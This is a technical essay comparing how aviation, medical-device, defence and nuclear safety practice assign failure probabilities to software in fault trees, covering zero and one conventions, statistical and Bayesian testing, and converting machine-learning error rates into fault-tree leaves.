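In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, an August 2024 discussion on a system safety mailing list, Ellims (2024) wrote that under FAA guidance software in a fault tree "should be assigned a failure rate of zero". Official texts do not support this. When challenged, Ellims cited a paragraph from the 1988 edition of AC 25.1309, which the FAA replaced eight days later. According to that paragraph, the circular's methods do not directly apply to software, because it is not feasible to assess the number or kind of remaining errors. Neither that paragraph nor the 2024 edition mentions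 a failure rate of zero.

The claim had come from long meetings with FAA specialists in digital engine controls. For these controls, the FAA (2014) recommends a numerical analysis, such as a fault tree, to show that a turbine engine's control system causes no more than one loss of thrust control per 100,000 engine flight hours. The analysis should include every component that can contribute, and the circular lists electrical, mechanical, hydromechanical and pneumatic elements. It covers software errors in separate chapters. The written guidance therefore leaves software out of the analysis, which the specialists may well have described as counting it as zero. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2024) distinguished what the FAA accepts from what the regulation requires, since the regulation is not restricted to hardware.

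If software and circuits share one computer, adding zero to the hardware rate for software is the same as adding nothing. But if software has its own leaf under an AND gate with a backup, the result depends on what the analyst deletes. Deleting the whole gate amounts to assuming that the software never fails, while deleting only the software leaf amounts to assuming that it always fails, because the backup's failure is then enough to cause the event. An instruction to leave software out therefore needs to specify what happens to the gate.

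The FAA does not treat all the other unknowns in the calculation the same way. It considers it infeasible to calculate how often crews or maintenance staff make mistakes, so the analyst may assume that the crew responds correctly to a warning if it is easy to recognise and the response doesn't overload them. Some weather, such as icing worse than the aircraft's certified limits, also has no accepted statistics, but the analyst must give it a probability of 1 unless they can justify a lower one. Giving software no figure in effect sets its failure rate to zero. Supporters could answer that developers can remove mistakes from a program but can't do anything about the weather.

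Jones (2024) objected in the discussion that a zero would be self-fulfilling, because nobody could then report software as the cause of a failure. Daniels (2024) replied that a zero means only that fault trees can't predict software failure rates, and that aviation deals with design errors through development assurance instead.

Daniels has the stronger argument if Jones meant the objection literally. Accident investigators don't need a software leaf in the fault tree to name software as a cause, and Daniels and Tudor mention a small number of accidents to which it contributed. But a weaker form of the objection still holds. When a part fails more often than expected, engineers can raise its rate in the tree and see the total change. The tree has nowhere to enter software failures, so the calculated total stays the same however many occur.

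In a message that Jones quotes, Ellims also explained that the FAA knows software is imperfect but assumes that the DO-178 process keeps software failure rates within an acceptable bound. That assumption is in effect a figure for software, although nobody has written it down.

### Effects on the ranking

The effect of a blank leaf is clearest when two computers run the same program. Suppose each computer's hardware fails with probability 10⁻⁵ in a one-hour flight, and losing both computers is catastrophic. If the hardware failures are independent, the calculated probability of losing both is 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁹. Now suppose the program contains a mistake that disables both computers with probability 10⁻⁸ per flight. The true total is about a hundred times the calculated probability and ten times the limit.

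An engineer who ranks the leaves will see only hardware in the ranking. Making each computer's circuits ten times more reliable cuts the calculated probability by 99%, but the true probability by only 1%. Leaving the software leaf blank has the same effect as the near-zero figure in Ashmore's tree, but gives a reviewer no absurd number to notice.

Leaving software out of the ranking does less harm in aviation because the assurance level depends on severity and architecture. A program whose failure would be catastrophic still gets level A work. In Ashmore's example, by contrast, the owner used the fault tree alone to decide whether to spend any money on a component. Aviation's method protects the effort spent on software, but it offers no way to compare the value of another year of software checking with that of a better circuit or a better backup.

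Under a rule of fail-safe design, the FAA requires designers to assume that any single component fails during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that the result is not catastrophic. If the computer is a single component, the aircraft has to survive its failure, so a designer can't remove the backup even if the fault tree makes it look worthless. The rule determines whether a backup must exist, but not how much to spend on making it more reliable.

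Common-mode analysis is the relevant check for the shared program. Analysts check whether the failures that the tree combines under AND gates are independent. The FAA wants them to consider errors in specification, design, implementation, installation, maintenance and manufacturing, as well as environmental conditions. If they can't show independence, they must treat the whole set as a single failure. The fail-safe rule then forbids that failure from having a catastrophic result, even if the calculated figure is 10⁻¹⁰.

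This check can catch the problem in the two-computer example because both computers obviously run the same program. It is harder to apply when the programs differ. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same requirements. The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed together substantially more often than independence would predict. Hatton calculated in 1997 from the same data that a majority vote among three versions was still five to nine times more reliable than one version. Separate development helped, but much less than multiplying the failure probabilities would suggest. An analyst who only decides whether two programs count as independent can miss this partial benefit.

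Regulators disagree on whether assurance is enough for a shared program. Daniels and Tudor report that, at a meeting one of them attended, EASA refused to accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a common error that could disable all the flight controls. They dispute the basis for this position, tracing it to a draft that EASA never formally issued and a position paper since withdrawn. EASA was promoting dissimilar software, and in 2022 it and the FAA were still trying to reconcile their views. EASA's doubt is reasonable in the two-computer example, where assurance would have to keep failures from the shared mistake below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, with no measurement to confirm it.

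### The airliner service record

Daniels and Tudor's best evidence for development assurance is its record in service. DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, dates from 1992, and 27,012 commercial jets were flying by 2021. They report that, up to then, nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to DO-178B software that failed to implement its requirements correctly.

The record excludes cases where software correctly carried out a dangerous requirement, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but a software leaf in a fault tree would have to include them. It also counts lost aircraft rather than software failures. Littlewood inferred from Boeing's accident statistics that critical computer systems on aircraft like the Airbus A320 had demonstrated a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour over hundreds of millions of hours. But that record is partly due to backups. If an independent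 backup prevents 99 of 100 software failures from destroying the aircraft, a loss rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is compatible with a software failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the record "extraordinarily impressive", but they object to using it as proof, before the next program enters service, that the program will be safe. They point out that an appeal to thirty years of experience is a statistical argument, although Daniels and Tudor set out to offer an alternative to statistics. To complete that argument, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following DO-178B or DO-178C was the reason. They could then estimate the probability that the same process will succeed for the next type of aircraft.

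Suppose fifty systems had all met the target. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives one chance in 52 that the next system will miss it. The estimate assumes the systems are alike and doesn't measure how badly the next one might miss. Littlewood and Strigini expect that any such calculation would almost certainly leave an unacceptably high probability of catastrophe over the life of an aircraft type, though testing and experience in service could reduce that probability.

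Their criticism shows that the record supports development assurance as a whole much better than it supports any particular new program, not that the practice fails. Littlewood mentions a regulator's advice to avoid a new type of aircraft until it has flown a few million hours without failure. Even three million such hours would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is a thousand times the limit for catastrophic failures.

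## The case for assuming that the software fails

Medical device makers start from the opposite assumption to aviation's. Under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, they must treat a software failure as certain when they decide how rigorously to develop and document a program. They then consider what else would protect the patient from harm.

The 2006 edition stated that there was "no agreement on how to determine the probability" of software failures using traditional statistical methods. If a hazard could arise because the software departed from its specification, "the probability of such a malfunction shall be assumed to be 100%". The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, quotes both passages and the 2015 sentence "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1". The 2015 wording applies the assumption only to determining the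 software's safety class.

That text, edition 1.1 of IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), is still current. It combines the original standard with its first amendment. A second edition may not appear until 2029, according to a July 2026 update from the Johner Institute, and an earlier draft of it kept the sentence about a probability of 1. The revision would replace the three safety classes with two levels, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025).

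### Safeguards outside the software

The safety class depends on the harm that could still happen once safeguards outside the software are in place. Software is class C if it could still contribute to death or serious injury, class B if the worst result is a lesser injury, and class A if it can't contribute to a hazardous situation or if the external safeguards make the risk acceptable. The manufacturer has to document the detailed design for class C, the architecture and its verification for class B, and little more than requirements, system tests and release for class A.

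The Johner Institute gives examples of safeguards that can lower the class. A mechanism may be shaped so that a motor can't trap a finger, a second program on its own hardware may check the first, or a user may check the values before treatment. A routine that monitors another routine inside the same software system may well make the device safer, but it can't lower the class.

The probability of harm can be below 1 even when the probability of software failure is set to 1. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* calls this one of the most misunderstood points in the field. *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) describes how manufacturers often calculate the probability of harm by multiplying the chance that a hazardous situation arises by the chance that it leads to harm.

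Suppose a program displays the wrong drug every time, a nurse overlooks the mistake once in 20 times, and one patient in ten reacts severely to the wrong drug. The probability of a severe reaction is then

1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or one in 200.

This is far below 1, but no hospital would accept it.

### Control categories for weapons

American weapons programmes follow MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). According to the standard, determining the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" and can't be based on historical data. Engineers therefore classify each function by the severity of the possible accident and by how much control the software has, which they rate using five software control categories.

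| Category | Software's degree of control | Work required if the accident could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nothing else can detect a fault and step in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | The same as for category 1 |
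| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant safeguards in either case | The same, without analysis of the code |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who does not have to act to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | None |

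If a programme skips the work for a catastrophic hazard in category 1 or 2, its manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a "high" risk.

The latest version of the standard is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is MIL-STD-882E with one set of changes. In *MIL-STD-882E*, two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), described a group that was reviewing the standard and had identified 62 gaps. A successor, MIL-STD-882F, was still only a possibility, and the group could instead recommend cancelling the standard and adopting one from outside government.

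### Smith's fault trees

The five categories are defined in words, so two engineers may put the same function in different ones. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, proposed checking the choice with a calculation. Smith, a safety engineer at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, gave every software failure a probability of 1, every hardware failure 10⁻⁴ and every operator error 10⁻³. He then drew a small fault tree for each way of meeting a category's definition.

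| Category | Failures that must coincide | Top event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software alone | 1 |
| 2 | Software display and operator | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | Software and two independent safeguards | 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | Software and two hardware safeguards | 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | Software and three hardware safeguards | 10⁻¹² |

Categories 4 and 5 have no fault tree because a software failure in those categories causes no accident. Smith derived a rule of thumb from the other categories. A top event value of 1 suggests category 1, a value from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁸ suggests category 2, and a value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² suggests category 3. Values between 10⁻³ and 1 need further judgement.

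With the software's failure probability set to 1, the result is in effect a count of safeguards, since each piece of hardware contributes a factor of 10⁻⁴ and each operator a factor of 10⁻³. The count can't separate categories 2 and 3 at 10⁻⁸, where the two trees are identical. This is a problem because, for a catastrophic hazard, the boundary between those categories is where engineers may stop analysing the code. The rule also depends on the assumed hardware figure. Three safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands give 10⁻⁶, which Smith's ranges would put in category 2 despite the extra redundancy.

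Smith tried the method on a larger tree for a fictitious launching system, with an inadvertent launch as the top event. The tree had separate leaves for software and for firmware, meaning programs built into a hardware device. With both set to 1, the probability of an inadvertent launch was 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, which suggests category 2. When he lowered the software leaves to 0.1 and left the firmware at 1, the probability fell to 3.77 × 10⁻¹², which suggests category 3. With the software leaves at 10⁻⁹, it was about 10⁻³². The design was the same in every run, so the change in category came only from the software figure. Smith kept category 2 as the conservative assessment.

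### What the assumption gets right

The launcher example supports the convention for a stronger reason than the one Smith gave. Making each software failure ten times less likely cut the total by a factor of about 270,000. If no minimal cut set had contained more than five software leaves, the total could have fallen by a factor of at most 100,000. Some cut sets must therefore contain at least six software failures, whose probabilities the calculation multiplied as if the failures were independent. Programs in one launcher may well share a specification, a supplier or a mistaken assumption, and then the true reduction would be much smaller. Setting the probability of every software leaf to 1 avoids this problem, because the product is 1 whether or not the failures share a cause.

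The rule uses a failure probability of 1 as an upper limit, which nobody has to defend because no probability can exceed it. The Johner Institute suggests that manufacturers can refute the 100% assumption by running a test in which the software gives the right output, but such a test refutes it only as an estimate. The institute would accept a failure probability of 10⁻² or less per use for new software that a manufacturer has developed professionally and tested almost completely. In the drug example, a figure of 10⁻² would reduce the calculated risk from one in 200 to one in 20,000, even though nobody had measured how often the program fails.

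Assuming that the software fails also gives designers a reason to add independent safeguards, since nothing else lowers the calculated total. Smith recommends considering more hardware controls or operator checks when a team wants a less demanding category. An assumed figure near zero instead makes the backup look worthless. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software where earlier models had hardware interlocks. An analyst who had assumed that this software would fail would have had to ask what else could stop an overdose.

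### Good and bad software score alike

The drawback of this assumption is that it gives no credit for better software. In Smith's tree for category 1, a program that fails once in 100 demands and one that fails once in a billion both produce a value of 1 for the top event. The calculation can't help a buyer choose between them, and a developer who spends a year removing mistakes can't use it to show any benefit. This matters most for software sold on its own, such as a program that recommends drug doses on a hospital's ordinary computers. Its maker has no machine to which it could add an interlock, so the main remaining safeguard is the people who read the output.

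The calculation can also hide a loss of software quality. Smith points out that a lower category may save money on demanding tasks such as code analysis. Suppose a team adds a third hardware safeguard, moves a catastrophic function from category 2 to category 3 and stops analysing the code. With Smith's figures, the calculated risk falls by a factor of 10,000. If the program becomes ten times less reliable as a result, the true risk falls by a factor of only 1,000, but the calculated reduction stays the same because the software figure was already 1. The change is still worthwhile in this case, but the calculated reduction would be the same if the software had become a thousand times less reliable.

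The convention can also be less cautious than it looks, because the calculation may still overestimate the reliability of the safeguards. Smith's tree has two hardware safeguards and a calculated top-event probability of 10⁻⁸. If the real program fails once in 10,000 demands, and one in 100 of those failures also disables both safeguards, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the supposed worst case. Before relying on the calculated figure, analysts still have to show that a software failure can't defeat the safeguards.

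Other contributors can also disappear from the results, as C did in Ashmore's example when the software had no backup and was certain to fail. Smith's tree for category 1 has no other leaves, so it would omit a motor that could cause the same accident by jamming.

### Classifying software or ranking improvements

Supporters of the rule can reply that it was meant to determine how much care a program needs, not to compare programs or improvements. On this view, engineers should use other methods to estimate risk and choose improvements.

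IEC 62304 supports this reply. The 2015 wording confines the assumption to safety classification, and the IEC leaves risk management largely to ISO 14971, a separate standard. Georg Heidenreich, a member of the German standards committee for medicine who followed the discussions in the international working group, says the 100% assumption was meant "for the safety classification only". In a comment that the Johner Institute reproduces, he expressly excludes using it to argue that a risk is acceptable or ALARP. According to the institute, some auditors and reviewers still hold manufacturers to the 2006 sentence. So the institute is right to object to them, but it has a weaker case against the rule itself.

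MIL-STD-882E supports the reply only in part. The Department of Defense states that the matrix combining severity with control category "is not an assessment of risk". A function in the most critical group needs more analysis and testing, but this does not make its design unacceptable. An appendix, which is guidance and not mandatory, also offers criteria for the risk from software defects, which assume that the defect has occurred. For a catastrophic accident, the risk is "high" if no independent interlock remains, "serious" if one remains, "medium" if two remain and "low" if three remain. An engineer who uses these criteria assumes in a risk assessment that the software fails, without estimating how likely the defect is to cause a failure.

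Smith quotes the rule on fault trees from a separate Pentagon handbook on software safety. Under this rule, "software errors in fault trees must be set to a value of one" if nobody has provided a supporting analysis or a rationale based on assurance. Since the rule covers fault trees in general, supporters can't say that American practice keeps the assumption out of risk calculations. But an analyst with suitable evidence may enter a figure below 1, and the quoted rule doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be or how low the figure may go.

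## The case for measuring the figure

The Pentagon's handbook lets an analyst enter a figure below 1 for software if evidence supports it. The most direct evidence comes from running the program many times and counting the failures. Ashmore argues that this is practical for some programs and that even an estimate "to within, say, an order of magnitude" would help people decide what to improve. In his own fault tree, for instance, the ranking depends only on whether the program fails more or less often than once in 1,000 demands.

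### The failure-free test rule

In statistical testing, engineers pick test cases at random, giving each case the probability it would have in real use. These probabilities make up the program's operational profile. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, describes statistical testing as the only kind that directly supports an estimate of reliability. Testers looking for mistakes choose awkward cases on purpose, so their failure count doesn't show how often the program would fail in use.

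Suppose the program fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below p, engineers run enough tests that a program as bad as p would have at most a 1% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.61 / p

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 95% confidence, 0.05 replaces 0.01 and the rule becomes 3.0 / p. At 99% confidence, a claim of 10⁻⁶ per demand requires 4.61 million tests without a failure. Ashmore takes this number from a 2011 paper by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues.

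For software that runs continuously at a constant failure rate, the same rule holds with hours in place of tests. IEC 61508-7, another part of the general standard for electronic safety systems, applies the rule to existing software. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, each covering a tenfold range of failure probabilities. The table shows the evidence needed to establish, with 99% confidence, that software meets the strictest end of each range.

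| Safety integrity level | Failure probability on demand | Tests without failure | Failure rate per hour | Hours without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 46 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 460 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion |

The copy of the standard's table in Daniels and Tudor has 460,000 hours for level 1. This must be a misprint, since the 95% figure beside it is 3 million.

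The 99% means that the tests would catch a program with a failure rate of p 99% of the time. This is different from the probability that this particular program is better than p, which also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before testing.

The rule also gives an upper limit, not an estimate. A program that has passed 4,603 tests may fail once in 2,000 demands or never. An analyst who enters the limit of 10⁻³ in Ashmore's tree will calculate that the software and its backup together contribute as much as the physical part C, although C may contribute nearly everything. With only 460 tests, the limit is 10⁻² and the pair's share could be from zero to 91%, so the tests can't show whether the pair or C contributes more. With 46,000 tests, the pair's share is at most 9%. Ashmore's test equipment could run that many in under three minutes on a single processor core.

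Daniels and Tudor say that engineers must start the count again after a failure during testing, and after any change to the program unless they can show that the earlier results still apply. In 1997 Littlewood and Wright worked out a more cautious treatment, in which engineers keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair made no difference. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the resulting numbers. An assessor who starts out regarding every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% sure that the program will handle the next 46. If one demand fails, the total rises to 9,229, and if two fail, it rises to 13,855.

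The engineers also need a realistic operational profile, test hardware that behaves like the real hardware, and an automatic way to recognise wrong outputs. When the profile is uncertain, Ashmore suggests testing with several different ones, which multiplies the work but leaves it manageable. Daniels and Tudor doubt that most programs have a constant failure probability for the tests to measure.

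### Sizewell B

The British nuclear industry has used statistical testing on the software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B reactor. The system's failure probability on demand had to be no worse than 10⁻³. The plant had other protections, including a hard-wired secondary system. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the required figure "with high confidence". They don't say how many tests this took, but the rule gives 4,603 for 99% confidence. Ashmore also cites estimates of the software's reliability that May, Hughes and Lunn published in 1995.

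The engineers could not have gathered the evidence from real emergencies. Demands on such a system may come a year apart, and at that rate 4,603 of them would take thousands of years. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this rarity also supports the rule's assumption of independence, since what happens on one demand is unlikely to affect the next one a year later. They also see good arguments that the failure probability stays roughly constant for some time.

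Testing could feasibly verify Sizewell B's target partly because the software had a backup. If a design allows one failure in a million demands and an independent backup fails once in 1,000, the software needs to achieve only 10⁻³, which takes 4,603 tests instead of the 4.6 million needed without a backup. This assumes that the software and the backup fail independently. Testing the program alone can't reveal what fraction of its failures would also disable the backup. If that fraction is one in 20, the software has to achieve about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which takes some 235,000 tests.

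### Testing every input

For a small enough program, engineers can replace the random sample with every possible input. Ashmore describes an automated test environment that his group at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used on a control algorithm already in service. It ran 320 test cases per second on each processor core. He suggests that a 32-core machine could therefore test, within 24 hours, every input to a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three one-bit flags. Those inputs add up to 27 bits, so the calculation is

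2²⁷ = 134,217,728 cases

134,217,728 / (320 × 32) ≈ 13,100 seconds, or about 3.6 hours

This is well inside Ashmore's 24 hours, and even 29 bits would take less than 15 hours. But every extra bit doubles the time, so a program with 64 bits of input, such as two 32-bit numbers, would take the same machine about 57 million years. Most of that time would be spent working out the correct answers from a formal specification. The program alone could run around a million cases per second on each core, but 64 bits would still take 18,000 years.

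A program that passes an exhaustive test matches its specification on every input, provided its output depends on nothing else, such as values stored from earlier runs. An analyst still can't enter zero as its failure rate, because the specification may be wrong, a possibility Ashmore leaves out of his argument. The tank's program could pass all 134 million cases and still close the inlet too late if the engineer who specified it underestimated how fast the pressure rises.

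Ashmore also proposes a partial version for software that monitors a process and shuts it down in certain conditions. Engineers may be able to test every input that calls for a shutdown if there are only a few million of them, even if the full set of inputs is far too large to test. This supports a figure for one leaf, the failure to request a shutdown when conditions require it. It doesn't cover unnecessary shutdowns, which can also be dangerous and need a separate argument.

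### The limit of testing

Testing cannot practically demonstrate the failure rates that airliners need. Showing that software meets a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 525,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would need 525 years. Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, set out this limit, and in 2022 Littlewood and Strigini still expected it to hold. For continuous software, Ashmore considers testing already impractical at much less demanding rates. Even 10⁻⁶ per hour would require millions of hours of testing, which he describes as "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

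Service experience accumulates faster than test hours, but still too slowly. If all 27,012 commercial jets in service in 2021 had each run the same program for 3,000 hours a year, reaching 4.6 billion hours without a failure would have taken 57 years, with no change to the program in that time.

This is one of the main reasons Daniels and Tudor give for rejecting statistical methods. Littlewood and Strigini agree about the limit but reply that many safety systems, like the one at Sizewell B, have much easier targets. They worry that rejecting statistics in general would encourage builders of those systems to rely on having followed good practice when they could have measured reliability. The reply is convincing for software that acts on demand and has a backup, but it offers little help with a flight control program that runs continuously and whose failure would destroy the aircraft.

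### Adding earlier evidence to the tests

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. They may have proofs about parts of the code, a record of how the same program performed in other equipment, or good reason to trust the developers. Bayesian inference combines such evidence with test results. The assessor expresses the earlier evidence as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of the failure probability, and then updates the distribution as test results come in.

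Nobody can justify a complete prior distribution for a new program. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and others have developed since about 2011, does not require one. The assessor states only a few probabilities that the evidence supports, such as a 90% chance that the program has no faults. The method then finds the least favourable result among all the prior distributions consistent with those probabilities.

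This caution can increase the testing required. Salako and Muhammad compare the assessor who needed 4,602 demands with one who commits to only three probabilities taken from the same even-handed prior. To support the same claim about the next 46 demands, the second assessor needs between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands, depending on where the dividing lines fall. So the method reduces testing only if the earlier evidence is strong.

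A belief that the program may have no faults at all is the most powerful kind. Strigini and Povyakalo studied this case in 2013, and its arithmetic is simple enough to follow. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the program is free of faults and has no opinion about how bad it is otherwise. The program then passes n tests. The least favourable possibility is that a faulty program would fail about once in n demands. A much worse one would probably have failed during the tests, and a much better one would do little harm. A program that fails once in n demands has about a 37% chance of passing n tests, so the chance of a failure on the next demand is at most about

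(0.1 × 0.37) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) × 1/n ≈ 0.039 / n

The next table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs. Its first row is the even-handed prior, which gives a chance of about 1/n.

| Belief before testing that the program has no faults | Chance of failure on the next demand after n successes | Successes needed for 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| No particular belief (even-handed prior) | 1 / n | 1,000,000 |
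| 50% | 0.28 / n | 280,000 |
| 90% | 0.039 / n | 39,000 |
| 99% | 0.0037 / n | 3,700 |

These are average failure probabilities, not 99% confidence limits, so they aren't directly comparable with the 4.61 million tests for 10⁻⁶. But the average is the right number for a fault tree when the software leaf appears once in a cut set and the other leaves are independent of it, because the top-event probability is then a constant plus a term proportional to the software figure.

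Compared with the even-handed prior, a 90% belief reduces the testing needed about 25-fold, and a 99% belief about 270-fold. After n successes, the even-handed prior gives a 50% chance of surviving another n demands, and the 90% belief raises this to at least 97%.

None of this is enough to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the same reasoning applies to hours of operation, as Salako and Muhammad broadly expect, an assessor who was 99% sure beforehand that the program had no faults would still need 3.7 million hours of testing, or more than 400 years. For 10,000 hours to be enough, the assessor would have to be about 99.997% sure. Fifty successful aircraft systems would support only about 98%, by the rule of succession. At this level, the software figure comes almost entirely from the prior belief. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that ultra-high claims need prior statements which "strongly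 influence the inference".

The approach is also fragile, because one observed failure proves that the program has a fault. If the assessor stated nothing beyond the 90%, the method then supports no claim, however many successes follow. Further statements help only partly. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor is 90% sure that the program has no faults and 99.9% sure that it fails less than once in 100,000 demands. If every test succeeds, the guaranteed chance of handling the next 10,000 demands without failure approaches 100% as the tests accumulate, but after a single failure it can never exceed 90.5%.

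Tests that influence one another are also a problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to such tests, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

### Error rates for machine learning

Neural networks make mistakes often enough that engineers can measure the error rate with a few thousand examples. This is usually a rate per image, but an analyst building a fault tree needs the probability of a dangerous event.

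*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input. It weights each input by how often it occurs in use, so a mistake on a common image counts for more than one on a rare image. Only mistakes that matter for safety should go into the fault tree. For a network that reads traffic lights, for example, mistaking red for green is dangerous, while mistaking green for red only causes delay.

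They apply this to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. In one path through their fault tree, a misclassified object leads to the vehicle failing to keep a safe distance from the equipment it is inspecting. The tree has no target for its top event. Dong and colleagues wanted to use the safety record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but found too little data.

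An ordinary test set may give the wrong rate even before any conversion. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the error rate in each, weight each estimate by how often its cell occurs in use, and add up the results. They tried this on three artificial data sets of points in a square.

| Data set | Error rate on the test set | Estimated error rate in use |
|---|---|---|
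| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

With sparse data, the two rates differ almost tenfold, enough to change a ranking. But the lower rate isn't necessarily the better one. When a cell contains no labelled examples, the method takes the network's own majority answer as correct, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell is scored as fully correct there. Dong and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions.

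Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, takes the next step by linking a neural network's performance on individual images to a leaf in a fault tree. The example system warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The network checks twelve successive camera images for the sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The leaf is the failure to confirm a sign that is there, with a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

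Suppose the network misses the sign in one image out of ten. The system fails only if at least seven of the twelve images are misses. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(at least 7 misses in 12) = Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12, ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The result is a quarter of the budget, so a network that misses one image in ten can be good enough. Pai calculates that the budget would allow a miss rate of up to about 12.4%.

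An analyst who entered the raw 0.1 would overstate the leaf two thousand times. The network would then dominate the calculation, and the owner might pay for a better one when the existing one already met its budget. The opposite mistake is just as easy. Suppose an underwater vehicle takes ten images a second during a one-hour inspection, and a single dangerous misclassification is enough to cause a collision. If the error rate is one in a million per image and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one in 36,000 images is

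1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.035

Entering the raw rate would understate this leaf's value by a factor of 35,000, and the network would look too reliable to deserve attention. The conversion depends on how many errors it takes to cause the event and how many inputs the network processes.

The converted figure is a fixed probability, not a rate per hour. Jahanian points out that a leaf with a fixed probability can't be expressed as a frequency. The analyst has to combine the probability with how often the situation arises. Pai assumes two signs in a four-hour flight, or one every two hours. With a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign, the system misses a sign about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour.

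The weak point in the conversion is its assumption that misses are independent. Successive images of one sign look much alike, so a network that misses the sign in one is likely to miss it in the next. In the extreme case, where it misses the sign in all twelve images or in none, the failure probability equals the single-image miss rate of 0.1, which is 500 times the budget.

A much milder dependence is enough to make the system exceed the budget. Suppose low sun makes one sign in 1,000 so hard to see that the network misses it in 90% of the images, while its miss rate for all other signs is 9.9%. Its average miss rate is then 9.98%, which meets Pai's 10% requirement. But the system fails on nearly all the hard signs, so its overall failure probability is about 10⁻³, five times the budget.

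Pai recognises that the images aren't independent and uses the binomial formula only to set requirements. Verification has to use realistic sequences of images and check the failure probability of the whole system as well as the miss rate. By the failure-free test rule, confirming that probability would take about 23,000 approaches to a sign without a failure. Pai separately calculates that the test set for the network needs at least 26,393 independent images. Twelve images of one sign don't count as twelve independent ones, so collecting either set means filming a very large number of signs.

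Pai expects aviation regulators to require failure probabilities for machine-learning components, although they don't require them for ordinary software. The warning system's fault tree already has a leaf for the neural network's missed signs but, following aviation practice, none for mistakes in the conventional code that decides when to warn the pilots. A ranking of the tree's leaves therefore includes the network but not the code, even if the code fails more often.

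## The case for an agreed figure and a sensitivity test

Nuclear risk analysts often have to complete a model of a whole plant before anyone has tested its software enough to support a failure figure. Leaving the software out treats it as perfect, which makes the model optimistic. In a fault tree made only of AND and OR gates, raising a leaf's probability can never lower the total, so perfect software gives the lowest total the tree can produce. In Ashmore's tree, the total is 10⁻⁵ if the software is perfect and 10⁻² if it always fails. Many analysts therefore enter a reasoned value between 0 and 1, then vary it to check whether their conclusions change.

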